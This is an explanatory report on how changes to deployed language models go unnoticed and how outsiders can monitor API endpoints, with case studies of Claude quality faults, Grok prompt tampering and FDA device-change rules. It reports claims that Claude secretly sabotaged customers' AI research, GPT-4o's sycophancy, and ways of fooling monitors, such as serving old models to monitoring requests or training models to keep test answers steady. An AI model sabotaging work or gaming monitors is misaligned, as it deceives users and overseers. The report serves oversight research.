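Suppose Claude normally gets 80 per cent of test questions right and the routing error lowers that by 10 percentage points on the requests it affects. (Anthropic has not published the real figure.) In early August, when $f$ was 0.8 per cent, the overall drop would have been 0.08 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the usual standard of significance, Anthropic would have needed nearly four million questions in each of two test runs. When $f$ peaked at 16 per cent, the drop would have been 1.6 points, and about 10,000 questions per run would have been enough. Testing the wrongly used servers separately would have taken only about 300 per run, because the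 full 10-point drop would have appeared there. An evaluation that never reached those servers would not have detected the error, however many questions it had.

Faults that produce an error message are much easier to detect. On 16 June 2026 about 10 per cent of requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) dates the start to 17:23 UTC and the first public notice to 17:29. The company noticed within six minutes because a computer can count failed requests. The routing error affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, but those requests all returned what looked like an answer.

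After the 2025 faults Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) on 23 April, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes did not affect programmers who used Claude directly through the API.

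On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. A message inside the product explained the change. In internal tests, medium effort had shown "slightly lower intelligence" but much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the old default.

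So Anthropic knew about this loss in advance and misjudged how much it would matter. It says in the same report that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "model" means the weights, which stayed the same, but a customer who pays for Claude Code and gets less thinking by default could reasonably disagree.

The second cause was a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic tried to save users money by deleting old reasoning once when they returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made requests take more computation, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached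 their usage limits sooner than expected.

This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

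On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no regression. While investigating the complaints, it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. Similarly, several apparently good changes together made GPT-4o sycophantic.

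Someone who used Opus 4.6 on default settings from the beginning of March would have gone through six changes in under seven weeks, counting the repairs. By 20 April they had roughly what they started with. A comparison of the first and last versions would have shown little difference, even though much of the time in between was bad.

| Change to Claude | In effect | Days | Who noticed first | What Anthropic added afterwards |
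|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | Users | Continuous evaluations on the live service |
| Corrupted characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | Users | A test for unexpected characters at deployment |
| Likeliest token discarded | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | 17 or 18 | Users | An exact method of choosing tokens |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | Anthropic, which expected a slight loss | Gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence |
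| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Users | More staff on the public version; more context for code review |
| Limits on answer length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | Broad evaluations of each model for every prompt change |

The table lists users as the first to notice the 2025 faults, based partly on The Decoder, which reports that internal checks did not catch the faults right away and that numerous user reports led to the causes. This gives users generous credit, because people complain about chatbots all the time, and early complaints are useful only if a company can tell which of them reflect a real change.

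Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026, sooner than in 2025, when it started several weeks after the first fault. It could also rule out the API and the underlying servers immediately, possibly because of the work it had done since 2025. But the new problems were in Claude Code itself, and many employees were using a different version from the one customers had. An outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had started doing less research before editing code (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's report does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms it describes largely match.

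### Hidden limits and sabotage claims

Anthropic said in October 2026 that it was trying to publish more reports on Claude's behaviour between model releases. One of these, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers Claude's actions on real websites, not changes to the served system.

In late November, Anthropic had to answer accusations that Claude was deliberately ruining customers' AI research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes a developer who compared two image models. One was built with Claude's help and trained for 24,000 steps, and the other was built with a Google model's help and trained for only 4,000. The developer also had the Google model audit other projects, and the audit attributed slowdowns to Claude's code. This is weak evidence of sabotage because it comes from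 one person's projects and code is often inefficient by accident.

Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". It also admitted that for two days in June it had secretly limited some AI research on its model Claude Fable 5, and called this a mistake. The admission makes the November accusations harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove them. A denial about training alone wouldn't rule out hidden limits imposed through filters or instructions.

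### Grok's altered instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three incidents in 2025 involving the instructions given to its chatbot Grok. In these cases the public noticed much faster, because the results were so strange.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt Grok used on X, according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI explained the change the following night. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the person responsible had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised additional checks and put the prompts on a public website. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder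 (2025).

In July Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts, so the effect of a new line is hard to predict. xAI's promises in May had not prevented another incident less than two months later. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for the cause of strange behaviour, but only once the prompt is in use.

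Anthropic's incidents were mostly losses of quality, whereas the Grok incidents were serious changes in behaviour. The Claude cases show that a change can affect a large share of users and still pass the developer's tests, which in 2025 included safety evaluations. Neither company's incidents show that a deployed model has secretly gained a dangerous ability.

These delays may also be longer than a developer would take to notice the effects of new training. Nobody at Anthropic intended most of these faults, so nobody was watching for them when they began. A company that retrains a model knows when it did so and normally tests the result before release.

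### Would anyone complain about a gain?

A developer would probably notice an intended gain sooner than an accidental loss, because it made the update to get that gain and measured whether it had succeeded. It also has a commercial reason to tell people about the gain. Users notice some improvements too, as forum reactions to GPT-4o's March 2025 update showed.

Unintended gains are harder to notice than losses. Suppose that training a model to fix software also makes it better at breaking into networks. Customers who never ask it to do that won't find out. Most people also learn roughly what a model can do and stop giving it tasks that are too hard. A decline makes their usual tasks start failing, but they no longer try the tasks that would reveal an improvement. Someone who does benefit may credit a better prompt, and people who discover that the model now helps with a crime have a strong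 reason not to report it.

Developers' procedures are also biased toward detecting declines. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that it needed users to report when Claude's answers were worse than usual, and in 2026 it tested its new prompt for regressions. Cursor checks new versions of its coding model for regressions. A release test that flags only lower scores will pass a model whose score on a hacking test has doubled.

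Repairs can also increase a model's capability without anyone recognizing the increase. Anyone who evaluated Opus 4.6 through Claude Code on default settings in March 2026 tested it at medium effort. On 7 April customers got high effort back. They saw this as a return to normal, but the model was now more capable than it had been in the evaluation, by an amount Anthropic has not published. Anyone relying on that evaluation would have had to repeat it.

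Filters can cause a similar problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when a prompt to Fable 5 seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, Anthropic's own apps could pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. An evaluator who didn't check the log could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5, and so underestimate it on the subjects where dangerous capabilities matter most. If Anthropic later relaxed the filter, users whose requests had gone to Opus 4.8 would get more capable answers from a model with the same name and weights, and would be unlikely to complain.

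Investigating unexpected rises in test scores as well as drops would partly solve this problem. It would cause more false alarms, and it works only for skills that somebody tests with questions hard enough to leave room for improvement. But a developer that already runs evaluations at every release would need to add little more than a second threshold.

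## Monitoring deployed models from outside

People outside an AI company can check for changes by sending a model's API the same request every hour and comparing the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for more than four months in the second half of 2025 with 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint and found 37 suspected changes. Almost all of these affected openly available models, and none affected a model served by OpenAI.

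### One letter in, one token out

Some APIs return log probabilities with each token of an answer, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top few candidates for that token. A token with a probability of 61 per cent has a log probability of about −0.5, and a token that is certain to appear has a log probability of 0.

Small changes show up much sooner in log probabilities than in the text. If an update lowers a token's probability from 61 to 55 per cent, the model will usually still answer the same way. Someone who sees only the answers would need about a thousand from each version to be confident of the difference, but a handful of log probabilities may be enough.

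Retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, so it tends to shift the token probabilities for every prompt, even prompts unrelated to the change. Chauvin and colleagues therefore check for changes by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token back. They also tried longer prompts, but a 33-token prompt improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Log probabilities also fluctuate when nobody has changed anything, because servers process each request in a batch with other people's and may use different machines each time. The researchers separate real changes from this noise with a permutation test:

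1. Collect $N$ answers from an earlier period and $N$ from a later one, with the log probabilities of the top tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one answer's list, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average over all $m$ tokens:

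$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and calculate $S$ again. Repeat this many times. The share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one is the p-value, and a low p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four answers from each period.

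| Token | Before | Average | After | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20, −1.22, −1.18, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.06, −1.08, −1.04, −1.06 | −1.06 | 0.14 |

So $S$ is 0.12. There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two groups of four. Only the real split and its mirror image give an $S$ as large as 0.12, because swapping even one pair of answers roughly halves it. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. This is good evidence of a change, even though the model would still nearly always give the same replies.

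### Accuracy and cost

To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They retrained some on up to 512 examples, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would find a bigger difference between the original and an altered version than between the original and itself. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

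| Method | What it sends | Score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, with 50-token replies | 67.0% | $146 |

The costs assume one round of requests an hour at the price of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The margins of error for the top two methods overlap a good deal, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate on average than asking algebra questions. But it is over two thousand times cheaper and clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions were reliable only once one in sixteen was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only once half were. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary retraining.

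All three methods had difficulty detecting updates made with LoRA, a form of retraining that takes less computing power and makes small, restricted adjustments to the weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary retraining.

### The 37 suspected changes

For the live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly answers with the next 24. They could not know when a company had changed something, so they needed a strict rule to avoid false alarms. An hourly test with a 5 per cent error rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year per endpoint. They flagged a change only if $S$ rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.

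An $S$ of 1 means that the probabilities of the top tokens have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The example above, at 0.12, is far below that. The field study could therefore have missed many of the small changes that the same method detects in the laboratory.

| Company | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
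| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

That is about one suspected change per endpoint every 14 months. The study gives little support for the claim that AI developers secretly retrain their models. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Also, 34 of the 37 occurred at Chutes, Fireworks, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe, which mostly host models that other companies developed. A hosting company has many reasons to change its software, its hardware or the precision of the weights, but few to retrain someone else's model. The other three changes were at xAI and Azure, and included one to Grok 4 and one to Microsoft's copy of GPT-4o.

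Some of the changes may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. But on Crusoe's copy of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a different token became the most likely one. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

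At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, so their having none is probably not luck. OpenAI seems to have kept these endpoints steadier than the hosting companies kept theirs, at least in terms of large changes. A few months later, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded many configuration codes behind a single dated OpenAI snapshot. The two results are compatible, because a code can change without affecting the answers, and a constant mixture of slightly different configurations would not trigger an alarm designed for lasting shifts.

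But these endpoints serve software developers and are separate from ChatGPT. One of them, a GPT-4o snapshot dated 6 August 2024, showed no change between June and December 2025. During those months, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and then adjusted GPT-5 at least twice. Someone who monitored only the snapshot would have missed all of these changes. They also couldn't have worked out which endpoint to monitor instead. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

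The study also had no endpoints from Anthropic or Google, because it could cover only companies that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, 23 per cent of working endpoints returned them. Companies can make monitoring more expensive by requiring longer replies. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. There is no sign that OpenAI did this to hinder monitoring, and the extra tokens would raise the yearly cost only to about $1.70.

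### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's top choice.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses among its options. Suppose only tokens A and B matter, and let $g$ be A's lead over B in the model's raw scores. At temperature $T$, the chance of getting A is

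$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

If the tokens are exactly tied, A appears half the time at any temperature. If a tiny update then gives A a lead of 0.01, its chance rises to 50.25 per cent at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice, but to 99.995 per cent at a temperature of 0.001. If A had begun with a lead of 1, it would have appeared every time at the lower temperature, both before and after the update. The researchers prove that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become nearly impossible to detect with ordinary prompts and extremely easy to detect with prompts that produce ties.

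Exact ties are common in practice because computers round the scores and servers add a little noise, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find border inputs, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at zero temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Later they send each prompt three more times and look for answers that have become much more or less common. A prompt with two equally likely answers would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts would do so in only about one check in a thousand.

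On an extended version of the earlier laboratory test, this text-only method scored 90 per cent at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 61 per cent at that cost and 88 per cent at $67 a year.

The researchers then searched 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 companies. With 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73 per cent of the endpoints. Using more prompts and paying for some models to reason before answering raised this to 78 per cent. They could not search two endpoints because these hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Other models with hidden reasoning would pose the same problem.

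That search measured how widely the method could work and did not look for changes. The monitoring had taken place earlier, on 53 endpoints from a separate list, once a day for 23 days. It found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. But 23 days is a short period, the two studies used different rules for what counts as a change, and the monitored models were cheap, averaging $1.20 per million output tokens compared with $12 for GPT-4.1.

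A public changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Two more may have similar explanations. Both involve a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected to a newer version that month, and the hosts in these two cases may have done the same.

### Alarms without causes

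Neither method can identify what caused a change, and neither can Stability Monitor, a similar system that sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the replies as a group. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system raised an alarm in December 2025 about a model hosted by a company called Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the change may not have affected anyone using the model.

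Some services change too often for an alarm to be informative. In November 2025, Stability Monitor recorded a change at nearly every check of the Chinese model Kimi K2 on the hosting company DeepInfra's service, but none on the service of Moonshot, its developer. The system can also be slow to detect changes. In controlled tests, it detected a compressed model at the next check but needed 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

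Monitoring an API cannot reveal changes made elsewhere, such as those Anthropic made to Claude Code in 2026. A company that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that this could produce inconsistencies that someone might discover, and that being caught would damage the company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

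### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

Finding out what has changed in a model requires asking it many questions on specific subjects. The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. It showed how much could change in three months under one product name, but not that a pinned version had changed, because OpenAI sold the snapshots as separate versions. The dispute that followed showed how easily people misread such results.

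In the first version of the study, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of correct answers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many people who already felt that GPT-4 was getting worse took this as proof.

The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. In the post's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither usually did the necessary divisions. The post also objected that the study had tested whether GPT-4's code would run exactly as delivered, but not whether it was correct.

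Chen and colleagues revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and also tested the code after removing any extra formatting. The table gives some of the revised results for GPT-4.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that works exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that works once formatting is removed | 52% | 70% |
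| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The critics were right about the code. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems, but it had started putting formatting marks around its answers, which stopped the code from running. An automated system that used the model would still have broken.

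The result on primes is harder to interpret. The revised test seems to show a real decline, but its composites were easier than the critics'. The critics left out every composite with a factor below 30, which removes roughly 95 per cent of the composites in the range. Most composites in the revised test must therefore have been easy to recognise, and more than half of all composites in the range are even. The March snapshot probably recognised the easy ones and guessed "prime" for everything else, which would score well on the revised test and badly on the critics' version.

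The main change was that the June version stopped working through the problem, even when the researchers told it to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the two versions' scores were much closer, at 59.6 and 51.0 per cent. GPT-4 may not have lost any mathematical knowledge, but a user who typed the same prompt in June got a worse answer.

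The critics distinguished between capability, which they said a model acquires in its initial training, and behaviour, which post-training adjusts. They expected updates to change behaviour a lot and capability very little. This was reasonable in 2023, but later updates have made it a poor general rule. DeepSeek's large improvement to R1 in May 2025, for example, came entirely from post-training. The distinction is still useful for interpreting test scores, because a low score may mean only that the tester needs a different prompt.

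For safety, it matters less whether an update creates a dangerous skill or makes an existing one easier to use, since either change lets users do more harm with the model. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions after the June update, and nothing suggests that the update was dangerous. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, answered slightly more of them, up from 2 to 8 per cent.

An average score can also hide how much a model has changed. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers were different. The June version corrected some old mistakes but made a larger number of new ones.

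Willison (2023) was also sceptical that GPT-4 was getting worse, and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But he said "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". With release notes, researchers could have settled some of the argument, or at least known where to look.

### Thirteen providers and no way to match a test to a product

An outsider who measures a change will usually want to know whether the developer's published safety results still apply. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 ICML paper, examined whether anyone could tell from the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It looked for a named version in the safety evaluation, a version identifier shown to API customers, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or limit the old results. None of the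 13 companies provided all three.

Abraham and Bucknall note that GPT-5's 40-page system card gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results, so a researcher who gets a different score from the API can't tell whether the model has changed since the safety tests or whether those tests used a different model.

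Anthropic comes closest to an exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. However, some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score helps avoid underestimating a risk, but that score is a poor baseline for measuring later changes. Customers also have to trust that the fixed name leads to the tested system.

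The ICML paper includes four small experiments. One sent the same prompts to a model for 30 days. The others compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, languages on one service, and safety responses that redirect the user without refusing. Behaviour varied in all four. But because no company had tied its service to a particular tested version, the researchers could not tell what caused the differences or whether the original evaluation had covered them.

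Contracts can also hinder outside monitoring. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of nine developers either forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere forbids it explicitly, though it has the highest percentage score in their disclosure ranking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and publish their methods.

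One technical solution would be attestation, in which the provider's infrastructure produces cryptographic evidence of which configuration answered a request. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend it alongside outside monitoring. This evidence would be much stronger than a version name, but it requires the provider's cooperation. A full mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer still takes a lot of computation. One method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, though less rigorous methods need less computation.

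### Measuring how much has changed

A tokenizer edit at Chutes, new hardware at Parasail and the replacement of a whole model at Together AI all triggered the same kind of alarm, but only the last is likely to have changed what a model could do. Ranking alarms by the size of the statistic would not reliably identify the serious ones, because the statistic measures the change in a model's response to the letter "x" or some other arbitrary prompt. An update that made the model much more willing to help with a crime could barely affect that response, while a harmless change to the system prompt could affect it a lot.

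Some methods give a better idea of what has changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare features of the text, such as sentiment, variety of vocabulary and how confident the writer sounds. They published the paper a week before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and such a monitor might have shown that the model's tone had become more positive. So far, though, they have mainly shown that the method can tell different models apart, which is easier than telling apart two versions of the same model.

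Measuring a change that matters requires a test designed for it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study made 248,400 API calls in three rounds over 13 months. It tested four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and another was no longer available by the same route. The fourth had the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the extra investment they received had fallen by about a fifth.

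A company that relied on the 2025 audit would have known the direction of the bias but misjudged its size. New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, whereas the model providers Facchini studied promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider did not give the promised notice. The study measured bias properly, but it needed a very large number of requests to cover one kind of decision.

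Chauvin and colleagues suggest monitoring models cheaply and running thorough tests only after an alarm. They mention DailyBench, which ran a small set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or 25 cents per run on each model. At the rate of changes in the 2025 study, running the same tests once at the start and again after each alarm would cost about 50 cents per model per year. Serious tests of skills such as hacking cost far more, but an institute could probably afford to repeat them once or twice a year for the most capable models.

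Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, a large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable shift in ordinary behaviour would only require the developer to update its documentation. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they acknowledge that a developer could train its model to keep its answers to the test questions steady while its other behaviour changed. Secret or rotating questions would make this harder.

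An outsider also needs results from before the change, because the old version may be gone by the time anyone suspects a change. Researchers already run many tests on hosted models for their own papers, but seldom in a form that others can repeat. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* argues that papers that depend on such models should include a small set of repeatable checks, such as whether the model refuses certain requests or uses tools correctly, with a machine-readable record of where the results came from. If conferences adopted this, later researchers would have at least some earlier results to compare with those of a changed model.

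## US medical device rules and the arithmetic of small changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been trying to define when a changed medical device needs a new review since shortly after Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. It tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one the FDA reviewed, however many came in between. This matters because a series of changes, each too small to detect statistically, can add up to a large one.

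### When a changed device needs new clearance

Many devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If FDA agrees, it clears the device. A binding regulation requires a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is not itself binding, helps manufacturers apply that rule with four questions:

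1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, it probably needs no new clearance.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared? Again, probably no new clearance.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably has to apply.
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, the manufacturer probably has to apply.

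If a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must apply for clearance even if its own tests go well. The effect can be good or bad, so a change intended to make a device much more effective is likely to need clearance for that reason alone. The rule applies even if the manufacturer calls the change a patch or a tweak. If DeepSeek had sold R1 as a diagnostic device, and its diagnoses had improved as much as its mathematics did in May 2025, the "minor" upgrade would very likely have needed a new review.

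When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it should assess them separately and together. When it makes them one after another, it should compare each new version with what FDA calls the original device, usually the one in its most recent clearance. If the cumulative effect crosses the threshold, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance, even if the latest change is trivial. Otherwise it must document the change. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) has the same rule for changes other than software, and FDA had already told manufacturers in an older notice to compare each change with their most recently cleared device.

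OpenAI's response to the update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows why it matters which version a company restores. OpenAI went back one version, to a model that had the same fault in a milder form. The exemption in the second question, by contrast, is for a return to the cleared specification.

FDA's system has weaknesses too. The manufacturer decides whether a change crosses the threshold, and FDA may not see the reasoning unless an investigator asks for the records. Each newly cleared version also becomes the reference for later changes. Since a 510(k) compares one device with another, a long series of clearances could in principle drift in the same way as a series of updates, although each clearance goes through an outside review.

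### Approving updates in advance

These rules are awkward for AI software, which often improves through retraining. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, an article on the ethics of medical AI, calls this "the update problem". Authorising only the submitted version gives up much of the benefit of machine learning, but authorising a system that keeps learning may expose patients to risks that develop later.

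Congress adopted a compromise in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The current edition of FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The December 2024 edition recommends that a plan have three parts:

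- A description of a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy, or accepting images from another make of scanner.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version fails because of something in the plan, the manufacturer must not release it. FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the product's labelling to tell users about the plan, the changes made under it and the device's current performance, so a manufacturer that follows this advice can't update the device without telling users. The plan may cover automatic updates,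 but it must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, for which FDA can seek seizure or an injunction.

Section 515C also stops unreviewed updates from becoming the standard for later devices. A manufacturer that cites a device with a plan as the basis for a new 510(k) must use the version from before any changes under the plan. The updated version becomes eligible only after FDA clears it in a later application.

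GE HealthCare's MIM Contour is probably a recent example. In August, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported that a developer can update its product, which appears to be MIM Contour, without starting a new review. Yesil Science is a minor outlet, so this is much weaker evidence than FDA's own clearance record would be. "Self-updating" may not mean that the software retrains itself, because a plan can also cover updates that staff make by hand.

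The approach is spreading. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general as a priority. An international forum of device regulators has also finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, according to a RAPS trade report, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Bio-creep

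Drug researchers sometimes run non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial uses the latest successful treatment as its comparison, quality can fall a little every time. Researchers call this bio-creep. With a margin of $\epsilon$, the total loss after $n$ treatments can be as large as

$$L_n = n\epsilon.$$

A margin of 5 percentage points sounds cautious, but ten treatments in a row could lose 50 points between them.

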